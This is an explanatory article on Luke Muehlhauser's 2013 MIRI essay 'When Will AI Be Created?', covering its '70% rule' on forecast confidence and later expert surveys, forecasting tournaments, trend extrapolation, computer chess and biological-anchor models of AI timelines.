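# Luke Muehlhauser's "When Will AI Be Created?" (2013) and its case for uncertainty about AI timelines

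## What the essay argued and what its conclusion allows

"When Will AI Be Created?" is an essay by Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI (2013) published it on its blog on 15 May 2013. Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could predict the arrival of human-level AI with much confidence, and he ended with two numerical limits on what a reasonable person could believe about the date.

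Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a human can. Writers also call it strong AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, in surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The definition specifies what a machine can do and leaves open how. In a later report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser defended this choice on practical grounds. He argued that capabilities are probably easier to forecast over long periods because economic incentives are tied more strongly to them than to particular technical solutions.

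An AI timeline is an estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. It is best given as a probability distribution over possible years, because a single date is ambiguous. "AI by 2040" could mean that the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have arrived by 2040, which makes 2040 the median date, or that the forecaster is nearly sure it will have arrived by then. Muehlhauser's limits allow the first belief but rule out the second.

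MIRI had an unusual stake in the question. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which Muehlhauser described in an online Q&A as the largest organization devoted to making smarter-than-human AI safe and beneficial. In April 2013 the institute held a party in San Francisco to celebrate its relaunch as MIRI and its turn to mathematical research. Its staff treated the question of when human-level AI would arrive as separate from how quickly such an AI could improve itself into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky published a 91-page report on the second question in the same month as Muehlhauser's essay.

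### A week of forecasts

An article by Kevin Drum, a blogger at the American magazine Mother Jones, prompted the essay. Drum opened with a scenario in which computers the size of a softball are smarter than people by 2040 and robots do all the work. He supported it with an analogy, which the LessWrong post *Kevin Drum's Article about AI and Technology* quotes at length. In 1940, someone starts filling an empty Lake Michigan with one fluid ounce of water, and the amount added doubles every 18 months. After 70 years there are a few inches of water here and there. By 2020 the lake is about 40 feet deep, and by 2025 it is full. Computing power had grown roughly this way for decades under Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip.

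Drum used the lake analogy to answer the complaint that the AI of 2013 did not look like much. In a post introducing the article, Mother Jones' *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013), he conceded that Watson (IBM's quiz-playing program) and driverless cars seemed like "pretty weak tea". But he argued that one should expect weak examples shortly before the end of an exponential process, so he counted them as evidence that AI was close. He also said that he meant the piece as provocation more than anything else.

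Other writers took up the subject within days. The Economist's blog remarked that Drum seemed to have "set the topic for the day", in a passage Siegel (2013) reposted on a robotics site in *In the long run, we are telepathic androids*. MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* opens with Drum's 2040, the rough agreement of the economist Karl Smith at Forbes and of "M.S." at The Economist, and a prediction by Moshe Vardi, the editor of a widely read computer science magazine. Techdirt (2013) reported Vardi's date as about 2045. These similar dates were not much evidence, and The Economist's blogger, for one, mainly wanted to add that robots would be telepaths.

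Muehlhauser also answered Drum in a short companion piece in Quartz, *Robots will take our jobs, but it's hard to say when*. He counted at least ten paragraphs on Moore's law in Drum's article and only one sentence on the difficulty of software. He objected to the confidence of Drum's conclusion that true AI would "very likely" be here "within a couple of decades".

### Decades or thousands of years

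Muehlhauser cited a 2009 conversation between Yudkowsky and the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson to show how far apart informed people could be. The conversation was filmed for bloggingheads.tv, and Aaronson (2009) posted it on his blog that August. Yudkowsky expected human-level AI within decades. Aaronson knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but he thought it could plausibly take thousands of years. MIRI's *New Transcript* confirms that the essay referred to this conversation.

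Years later, after he had changed his mind, Aaronson recalled in *On being wrong about AI* that he had said his "uncertainty was in the exponent". He meant that he did not know how many digits the number of years had, whereas most uncertainty about a date is within a range, say 30 to 60 years. When Yudkowsky expressed disbelief, Aaronson repeated the claim.

A gap this large matters because people would act differently at either end of it. Aaronson, who expected a late date, had already argued in *The Singularity Is Far* that the prospect of superintelligent machines did not excuse anyone from dealing with war, poverty, disease and climate change. In January 2013, Yudkowsky explained how his own priorities depended on the date, in the comments on a LessWrong post by ahartell (2013), *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)*. If he believed that the median date was near the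 end of the century, he would put almost all his current time and funding into launching the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches reasoning skills. He would also write much more about biological catastrophes and global warming. He might still work on AI safety, but mostly for the benefit of his successors.

### The argument in outline

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, summarized the essay for an online group reading Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence. In her summary, Muehlhauser suspected that surveys of experts oversampled optimists, and he noted that research on forecasting has found that experts typically get this kind of prediction wrong. He argued that extrapolating hardware trends probably fails because AI also needs software, and that software progress is less smooth and hard to measure. Progress could also speed up or slow down because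 of events such as an end to Moore's law, the exhaustion of easy discoveries, a collapse of society or a change in the incentives to build AI. Muehlhauser concluded that great uncertainty was warranted. He suggested four ways to improve forecasts: state them as explicit numbers, combine many people's forecasts, name in advance the "signposts" that would show how AI was progressing, and break the problem into smaller parts. He followed some of this advice by signing up for DAGGRE, a forecasting program at George Mason University.

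### The 70% rule

*MIRI May Newsletter* reproduces the essay's conclusion in full. Muehlhauser considers it unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI is "fewer than 30 years away", or to be 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away. He writes that anyone with such confidence in either claim "is pretending to know too much". These two limits can be called the 70% rule.

Let T be the number of years from May 2013 until human-level AI arrives, and count "never" as more than 100 years. The rule then says:

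- P(T < 30) < 0.7
- P(T > 100) < 0.7

The second line means that the chance of AI within 100 years must be more than 30%. In terms of percentiles, the 70th percentile of a forecaster's distribution must fall after 2043, and the 30th percentile must fall before 2113.

A simple model shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that AI has the same chance p of arriving each year, given that it has not yet arrived. The chance that n years pass without it is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The near limit requires (1 − p)³⁰ to be greater than 0.3, which holds if p is below about 3.9%. The far limit requires (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ to be less than 0.7, which holds if p is above about 0.36%. The median arrival date, when (1 − p)ⁿ falls to one half, is about 17 years away at the highest permitted p and about 194 years away at the lowest.

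| Yearly chance of arrival | Chance within 30 years | Chance of more than 100 years | Median date | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 84% | 0.2% | 2024 | Forbidden |
| 3.9% | 70% | 2% | 2030 | Upper limit |
| 2% | 45% | 13% | 2047 | Allowed |
| 1% | 26% | 37% | 2082 | Allowed |
| 0.36% | 10% | 70% | 2207 | Lower limit |
| 0.2% | 6% | 82% | 2359 | Forbidden |

Under the rule, one person in 2013 could expect AI around 2030 and another could expect it around 2207. The highest yearly chance the rule permits is about eleven times the lowest.

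Forecasters don't have to assume a constant yearly chance, though, and with other distributions the median can fall anywhere. The rule only forbids putting 70% or more of one's belief on either end. A forecaster who put 60% on AI before 2020 and 40% on some date after 2200 would have a median before 2020 and would break neither limit. Another who gave AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 65% chance of never arriving would also stay within the limits, but would have no median date.

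The rule only sets a ceiling on two probabilities: that AI will arrive within the next 30 years, and that it will arrive after 2113. It therefore allows a forecaster to be certain that AI will arrive in 2080. Muehlhauser almost certainly did not want that result, since he offered the statement as an admission that he could not predict AI. His numbers are looser than the sentence they are meant to make precise. He wrote that the rule constrains his own distribution "quite a lot", which is true if one starts from a field in which people name both 2040 and the year 5000.

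The rule also depends heavily on the threshold, which Muehlhauser simply stipulated ("Let's say 70%"). A 50% threshold would have been much stricter, requiring every forecaster's median to fall between 2043 and 2113. A 90% threshold would have allowed medians from about 2022 to about 2671 in the constant-chance model. He acknowledged that he had not explained his reasoning in detail, and he invited people with different distributions to justify theirs.

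### Whom the rule excluded in 2013

Drum is the clearest case. If "very likely" means 70% or more, then his forecast of AI within a couple of decades breaks the near limit, which rules out that much confidence even for 30 years. In the constant-chance model, the highest permitted yearly chance gives only a 55% probability of AI within 20 years. Drum could have satisfied the rule by keeping 2040 as a median date and dropping the "very likely". That may explain why one LessWrong reader, who followed a link to the essay from the discussion of Drum's article, thought it largely agreed with Drum's time frame.

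Vardi's forecast shows how sharp the essay's 30-year cutoff is. The conclusion allows any amount of confidence that AI would arrive in 2045 itself, because 2045 is 32 years after 2013, but it rules out the same confidence about 2040.

A disagreement within MIRI's own circle fell well within the essay's limits. Yudkowsky's January 2013 comments describing his alternative plans were a reply to Carl Shulman, who also took part in the institute's discussions of AI timelines. Shulman had put his median for "loosely human-level AI" near the end of the century, assuming no catastrophe stopped progress first. Yudkowsky was astonished and called the estimate "enormously optimistic", because he expected AI to end in disaster by default and a later date meant more time to prepare. When he later asked for an exact figure, Shulman averaged several recent predictions and arrived at 2083.

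Shulman's reasons mostly concerned the pace of progress. AI research had already had some 60 years of steadily cheaper computing, and hardware progress would probably slow. Large innovations in areas such as games, speech and vision did not seem to be coming faster than before. Yudkowsky replied with a list of what he would have to conclude if AI did not arrive until 2120, including a near-total halt to Moore's law within 10 to 20 years, stagnation in academic AI research and a broad economic slowdown.

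Shulman's median of 2083 satisfies the rule whatever the rest of his distribution looks like, because he could have put at most 50% on the years before 2043 and at most 50% on the years after 2113. His assumption about catastrophes changes little, since he could have exceeded the limit on dates after 2113 only by giving such a catastrophe a probability of at least 40%. Yudkowsky's position is harder to judge. His list implies that he gave dates after 2113 a low probability, which the rule permits, but he stated no probability for AI before 2043, and only a high one would have broken the rule.

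The exchange puzzled another commenter, Joshua Fox, who had assumed that the institute's core researchers had long ago agreed on a probability distribution for a question so central to their work. They had not, and Yudkowsky wrote that he had never heard Shulman's estimate before. This modestly supports Muehlhauser's view of the subject, because two people who knew the same literature and took each other seriously still disagreed enough to surprise each other. The rule also gave no grounds for preferring Shulman's estimate.

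The rule also excluded anyone who was at least 70% sure that human-level AI was impossible or centuries away. Aaronson did not put numbers on his "uncertainty in the exponent," so whether the rule excluded his 2009 view depends on how one does so. One natural reading is to spread belief evenly over the powers of ten. If the wait is equally likely to fall between 10 and 100 years, between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000, the median is about 300 years and the chance of more than 100 years is two thirds, so the rule narrowly allows his view. If the range extends to 100,000 years, that chance rises to 75% and the rule excludes it.

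## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

One way to settle a disagreement like the one between Yudkowsky and Shulman is to survey many experts, which forecasters call expert elicitation. Muehlhauser gave this method little weight, partly because he suspected that surveys oversampled enthusiasts. He also thought that even a representative sample of AI researchers would forecast badly, because they never get the feedback that experts learn from.

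### Enthusiasts and missing feedback

The surveys available in 2013 support the suspicion about enthusiasts. h+ Magazine (2010) published highlights from a survey of participants at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence, most of whom expected AGI fairly soon. A table in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* gives their median answers as a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. In a 2006 poll at AI@50, a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 82% of respondents said that human-level AI was more than 50 years away or would never come. People who doubt that AGI is possible seldom attend conferences about building it. But the AGI researchers might have been optimistic because they knew more, so the difference doesn't show which group was right.

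In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used psychological research on when experts perform well to describe the problem of feedback in AI prediction. Experts do best at repetitive tasks that they can break into parts, and above all when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, while a researcher who predicts AI in 30 years may have retired by then. The only feature of AI prediction that Armstrong and Sotala found clearly favored good performance was that people expect some errors.

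Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is hard work that produces results at a fairly steady rate, and project managers are quite good at predicting it. Insight is a new idea, and nobody knows how to schedule one. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century mathematics problem, because nobody knows how to estimate how long it would take to solve. Anyone who forecasts that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain speed is treating AI as pure grind, and needs to show that no new ideas are necessary. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

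### The database of predictions

Armstrong and Sotala then looked at what people had predicted. Researchers at MIRI had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to one date, taking the midpoint where the predictor gave a range. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast, that AI was 16 to 25 years away, accounted for 21 of the 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%).

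Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed much the same pattern. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sample is small and long-range predictions from recent decades could not have failed yet. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They rejected this idea because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

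Their comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise at all. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a layperson who deferred to experts could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong redid the count by profession:

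| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These percentages come from very small samples, but they remove the support for the claim that experts predict like everyone else. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is what Muehlhauser's complaint about enthusiasts would lead one to expect. The predictions still cluster, though less strongly, with 36% of them putting AI 10 to 25 years away. Nobody had publicly reported the error in 2013, so a reader at the time could reasonably have accepted the original comparison.

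### Michie's poll

The database mostly contained public statements, which people with striking opinions are more likely to make. A poll also reaches people who would not have volunteered a date. Muehlhauser considered one poll more representative than most. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, reported its results in 1973. According to *Michie Survey* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, the participants were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. AI Impacts found little description of the method and could not tell whether Michie ran the poll himself.

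*Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post Armstrong wrote on Sotala's behalf in February 2013, gives the counts for the 63 people who answered the question about timing. The dates below count from 1972, the year of the poll.

| Answer | People | Date implied | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 1977 | No answers to score |
| 10 years | 1 | 1982 | Wrong |
| 20 years | 16 | 1992 | Wrong |
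| 50 years | 20 | 2022 | Wrong on a strict definition |
| More than 50 years | 26 | After 2022 | Right on a strict definition |

The 17 people who answered 10 or 20 years were wrong on any reasonable definition. The 50-year answer is harder to score. No system in 2022 could do the full range of intellectual work that a human can, so on that standard 37 of the 63 expected AI too early. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and someone who takes "human-level" to mean fluent conversation on almost any subject could say that the 20 people who answered 50 years were right almost to the year. The options were also coarse. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that a person who expected AI in 35 years might have rounded up to 50. Someone who expected it in 60 might have rounded down, and their actual forecast could still turn out to be right.

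Michie's respondents were fairly cautious. Their median answer was 50 years, while most later surveys have produced medians of 30 to 40. Read as a single probability distribution, the poll gives between a 27% and 59% chance of AI within 30 years and at most a 41% chance that it takes more than 100. This distribution would have satisfied the 70% rule had the rule existed in 1972.

Michie's poll gives some reason to doubt the common story that early AI researchers were absurdly optimistic. Grace noted that the MIRI collection contained only eleven other predictions from before 1980, compared with the poll's 63 answers. Some early researchers did make wild public predictions, but their colleagues seem to have been more careful when asked. Sotala drew a similar conclusion, but cautioned that it rested on a single poll.

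### Surveys since 2012

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Estimates again varied by group. In the reading group's table, the AGI researchers reach 90% in 2065 and the members of a Greek AI association in 2093.

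AI Impacts later ran much larger surveys that deal better with the problem of enthusiasts. It wrote to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, whatever they thought about human-level AI. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and a check on the 2023 survey found that most groups had responded at similar rates. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 13-year drop between the last two surveys came after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

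The 2023 survey also shows how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question. AI Impacts defined HLMI as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should be possible no later than HLMI. Yet respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance only by 2116.

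Those two dates lie just beyond the two boundaries in Muehlhauser's conclusion, 2043 and 2113. Ten years after the essay, changing the question's wording moved AI researchers' combined answer across the whole range between those boundaries. At least one of the two answers must be badly wrong, and the survey provides no way to tell which.

Even a single date from these surveys depends partly on who analyzes them. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst has to fit a continuous distribution to each respondent's three points and then combine the distributions. Both steps require judgment calls.

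### How the forecasts scored

The 2016 survey also asked about particular skills, and enough time has passed to check some of the answers. For example, respondents expected AI to write high school essays by 2026. ChatGPT could do this soon after its release in late 2022, so their estimate was about three years too late, a respectable error for a forecast made that far ahead. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander credited the 352 experts surveyed with predicting the AI revolution when nobody else did.

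Researchers' forecasts for mathematics were far worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the solution is correct, it came almost three decades before the median estimate. Armstrong and Sotala had warned that nobody can schedule an insight, and that unpredictability can mean early breakthroughs as well as delays.

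Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had similar trouble. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite the figure while arguing that AI may arrive suddenly, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One surprise doesn't prove much about calibration, since about one in 43 events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 2.3% chance should happen.

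Todd's wider comparison suggests that it was part of a pattern. Over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were higher than most people's, but in August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

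Other short-range forecasts went better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, and people who expected human-level AI soon scored about as well as people who expected it late. Accuracy on next year's benchmarks therefore helps little in deciding whose AI timeline to trust.

In 2015, AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* estimated that timeline predictions were probably too optimistic by roughly decades, especially when people volunteered them. Muehlhauser worried about a similar bias among enthusiasts. That was a fair reading of the record up to 2013, when the only forecasts anyone could score were the ones that had failed. Most errors in the past two years have been too pessimistic, including those of forecasters who weren't selected for optimism.

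### The newest expert dates

The most recent dates for AGI from a large expert panel come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Under its demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and running it must cost at most five times as much as the human labor.

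The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so one has to multiply their probabilities by 0.8. That leaves a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% (not 50%) by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s.

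| Survey | Taken in | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie's poll | 1972 | 2022 | 50 |
| AGI-09 participants | 2009 | 2040 | 31 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, full automation | 2023 | 2116 | 93 |
| LEAP experts, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 2026 | 2050 | 24 |

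The panel also predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs for them. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result close to that, 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panelists also answered several months before the apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, so they might give different AGI dates now.

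### Four proposals for better forecasts

Forecasters have since tried all four of the methods that Muehlhauser proposed.

Explicit quantification has been the clearest success, because it allows forecasts to be scored more precisely than a word like "unlikely" would. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, and it happened, so their forecast scores 0.95, where the worst possible score is 1.

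Numerical forecasts can still mislead if the question is confusing. An early LEAP survey asked what percentage of panelists would eventually say that "rapid" progress had taken place by 2030. The institute reported the average answer, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a person could be certain that rapid progress was not coming and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it had taken place. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

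The survey questions about essays and Millennium problems can serve as signposts, but forecasters rarely state beforehand how much each one should change their AI timelines. Two people can therefore see AI pass the same signpost decades early and draw opposite conclusions.

Breaking a forecast into parts can give experts some of the feedback they lack, because the parts may come true or fail long before the whole does. Models that estimate the computing power AI needs use this approach. But the gap between the 2047 and 2116 forecasts shows that people can arrive at very different dates depending on whether they divide the same future into tasks or occupations.

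Muehlhauser's model for aggregating forecasts was ACE, a forecasting program at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. MIRI (2013) pointed to it in a follow-up post nine days after the essay. Several university teams competed in ACE to find the best ways of eliciting and combining forecasts. They included DAGGRE, the George Mason project that Muehlhauser joined, and the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters. MIRI's link to DAGGRE was modest, but the later tournaments and panels on AI grew out of the same line of work.

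Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most people share. The ACE teams worked mainly on questions about world politics that events would settle within months, so they could learn which methods worked. Nobody can do that yet for human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise points out that experts have no track record on AGI. It also reports that in 2025 a quarter of the LEAP experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

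Combining forecasts has so far recorded the disagreement about AI timelines more than it has reduced it. Most of the average forecasts have moved earlier. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) notes that the median date for the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates, and that none seemed especially reliable.

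Even skilled groups of forecasters disagree about AI timelines. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with those of Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Tournament participants put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 1%, while Samotsvety put it at 31%. For 2050, the figures were 21% and 63%. The two groups roughly agreed only for 2100, at 75% and 81%. Different definitions of AGI probably explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a 30-fold difference in the 2030 forecasts.

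The gap remained in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed progress. Such a system would not have to meet LEAP's standard for every occupation, but someone who expects it in 2027 would find the LEAP experts' median of 2050 hard to accept unless they also expect the rest of the work to take another two decades.

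## Trend extrapolation and the events that could break a trend

Lifland and colleagues rely partly on trend extrapolation, which projects a measured past trend into the future. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) cited a review of old technology forecasts which suggested that quantitative trend analysis usually beats expert judgment. But he put very little weight on the trend AI forecasters used most, the falling price of computing power.

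### Computing power without software

In a typical hardware forecast, the forecaster estimates how much computation a human brain does, then extends the price trend for computers to find the year when that much computation becomes affordable. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* puts Drum's 2040 forecast in this category.

Estimates of the brain's computation vary widely. In a magazine column of the early 1990s, the futurist Ray Kurzweil noted that a Ricoh chip could simulate 128 million neural connections per second. He estimated that the brain handles 150 million times as many, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ per second, and expected computers to match it around 2020. The roboticist Hans Moravec's figure was 10¹³ operations per second, according to a passage that the AI researcher Paul Christiano quotes in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). If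 one operation handles one connection, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 1,900, or about eleven doublings. At Drum's rate of one doubling every 18 months, computers would reach the higher estimate about 16 years after the lower one.

Software is the bigger problem. Muehlhauser reported that, by a method associated with Moravec, computing power equal to a brain's cost about $3 an hour in 2015, yet nobody could buy human-level AI at any price. He also quoted the remark that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but nobody could build a tiny robot that survives on its own outdoors as a bee does. Some forecasters added years for the difficulty of software, but every such adjustment he had seen seemed to be based on intuition.

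Extrapolating software progress directly was no easier, because it comes in jumps and lacks good measures, two problems that *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists among the essay's objections. Measurement is difficult even in chess, where the records are unusually good. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings jumped in 2008 by about four years of normal progress. The association had apparently introduced a strong new version of the program Rybka and faster computers at the same time, so its ratings alone don't separate the two effects.

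Fallenstein and Mennen's 2013 analysis, which is on AI Impacts' list, used little more than the age of the field, then about 60 years, rather than any trend. It gave a median of about 60 more years until a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent. In the simplest version of such a model, the chance of waiting more than n further years is 60/(60 + n). That gives a 33% chance of a sign within 30 years and a 38% chance that it takes more than 100. If the same numbers are applied to human-level AI itself, both are well below the limit in the 70% rule.

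### Computer chess

Chess is also the best counterexample to the essay's pessimism, because extrapolation worked there while experts disagreed. In 1984, experts on a conference panel did not agree on whether a machine would ever beat the world's best player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Five years later, 43 computer scientists and strong players at the World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton estimated when this would happen. The mean was 2005 among those who named a year, and the median was about 2000 (Phelps and Whitley 1993, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, a chess newsgroup discussion). IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

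Kurzweil had predicted 1998. According to *Kurzweil Says It's Just a Matter of Time* (2002), he noticed that chess computers were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best humans stayed about level. Elsewhere he put the leading machine's 1990 rating at 2400 and the human champion's at 2800. At 45 points a year, that gap closes in just under nine years. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he instead described calculating the date from the speed of special-purpose computers and the number of moves they would have to look ahead.

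| Forecast | Made in | Predicted year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Levy's extrapolation of ratings from 1967 to 1985 | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Kurzweil's extrapolation | Late 1980s | 1998 | 1 year late |
| Median at the championship | 1989 | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| Mean at the championship, without "never" | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy's own estimate | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
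| Robert Hyatt's revised estimate | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |

The experts did better than people usually say. Their median forecast was no further off than Levy's extrapolation, and people remember Kurzweil's forecast partly because it came true. Some individual errors are more instructive, such as that of Levy, an International Master who wrote about computer chess. He extrapolated a date of 1994, but three years later gave 2014 as his own estimate.

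Hyatt, who co-wrote the chess program Cray Blitz, had answered 2000 in the 1989 survey. By 1993 he thought it would take longer, because programs could not judge an isolated passed pawn. No enemy pawn can stop such a pawn, but no friendly pawn beside it can defend it, so it can win a game or become a burden. Hyatt doubted that a program could beat Kasparov by searching through moves unless it also had better chess knowledge. He based this software argument on expert knowledge of a specific obstacle, but four years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov, largely getting around that obstacle with more computing power.

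Extrapolation worked in chess because the trend met two conditions:

- **It was steady enough to extrapolate.** Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, shows computer ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. That is about 46 points a year, almost exactly Kurzweil's rate. AI Impacts found no jump worth ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.
- **A known level of it implied the event.** Chess ratings are defined by expected results. A player rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time, as a post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, explains, and two players with equal ratings should do equally well. Nobody had to guess what rating a machine would need to challenge the champion.

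Computing power met the first condition for decades but not the second, since nobody knew how much of it would produce human-level AI. Chess ratings also fail the second condition when used to forecast AI in general. Many people had long thought of chess as a sign of general intelligence, and anyone who took that literally and followed Kurzweil's trend line would have expected human-level AI around 1998.

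The steady rise in ratings also depended on rapidly growing inputs. Moravec reports a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore, or about 23 doublings. That is about 80 rating points per doubling, or fewer if part of the gain came from better ideas.

Christiano used old and new chess programs to compare the contributions of hardware and software. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. But software mattered much more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs gained too little from extra computing. A forecaster who uses hardware trends therefore has to account for software too.

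### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to do this in a 2020 report. Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a sufficiently capable system, whereas earlier forecasters had mostly asked when a computer could run as fast as a brain. Training a system takes far more computation than running it. The model estimates how much computation the training would need with 2020 algorithms, and reduces that amount each year as algorithms improve. It then compares the requirement with how much computation developers could buy as chips get cheaper and budgets grow.

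The "biological anchors" are reference points for the first step. A low anchor is the computation a person's brain performs over 30 years of learning. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 10⁹ seconds, that is about 10²⁴ operations. The highest anchor is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which estimate the computation needed to train an artificial neural network of about the brain's size. Her median requirement was around 10³⁵ operations, and her median date was around 2050.

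This was a serious attempt to meet the second condition, because it replaced a single guess about the brain with a distribution over 17 orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky objected that the anchors had no real connection to what they were supposed to predict, because brains and computers use computation so differently that you can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He compared the method to noting that a brain runs on about 20 watts and predicting AI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts. How much computation AI requires depends on what its designers know, and we can't learn what they will know in 2040 from biological measurements.

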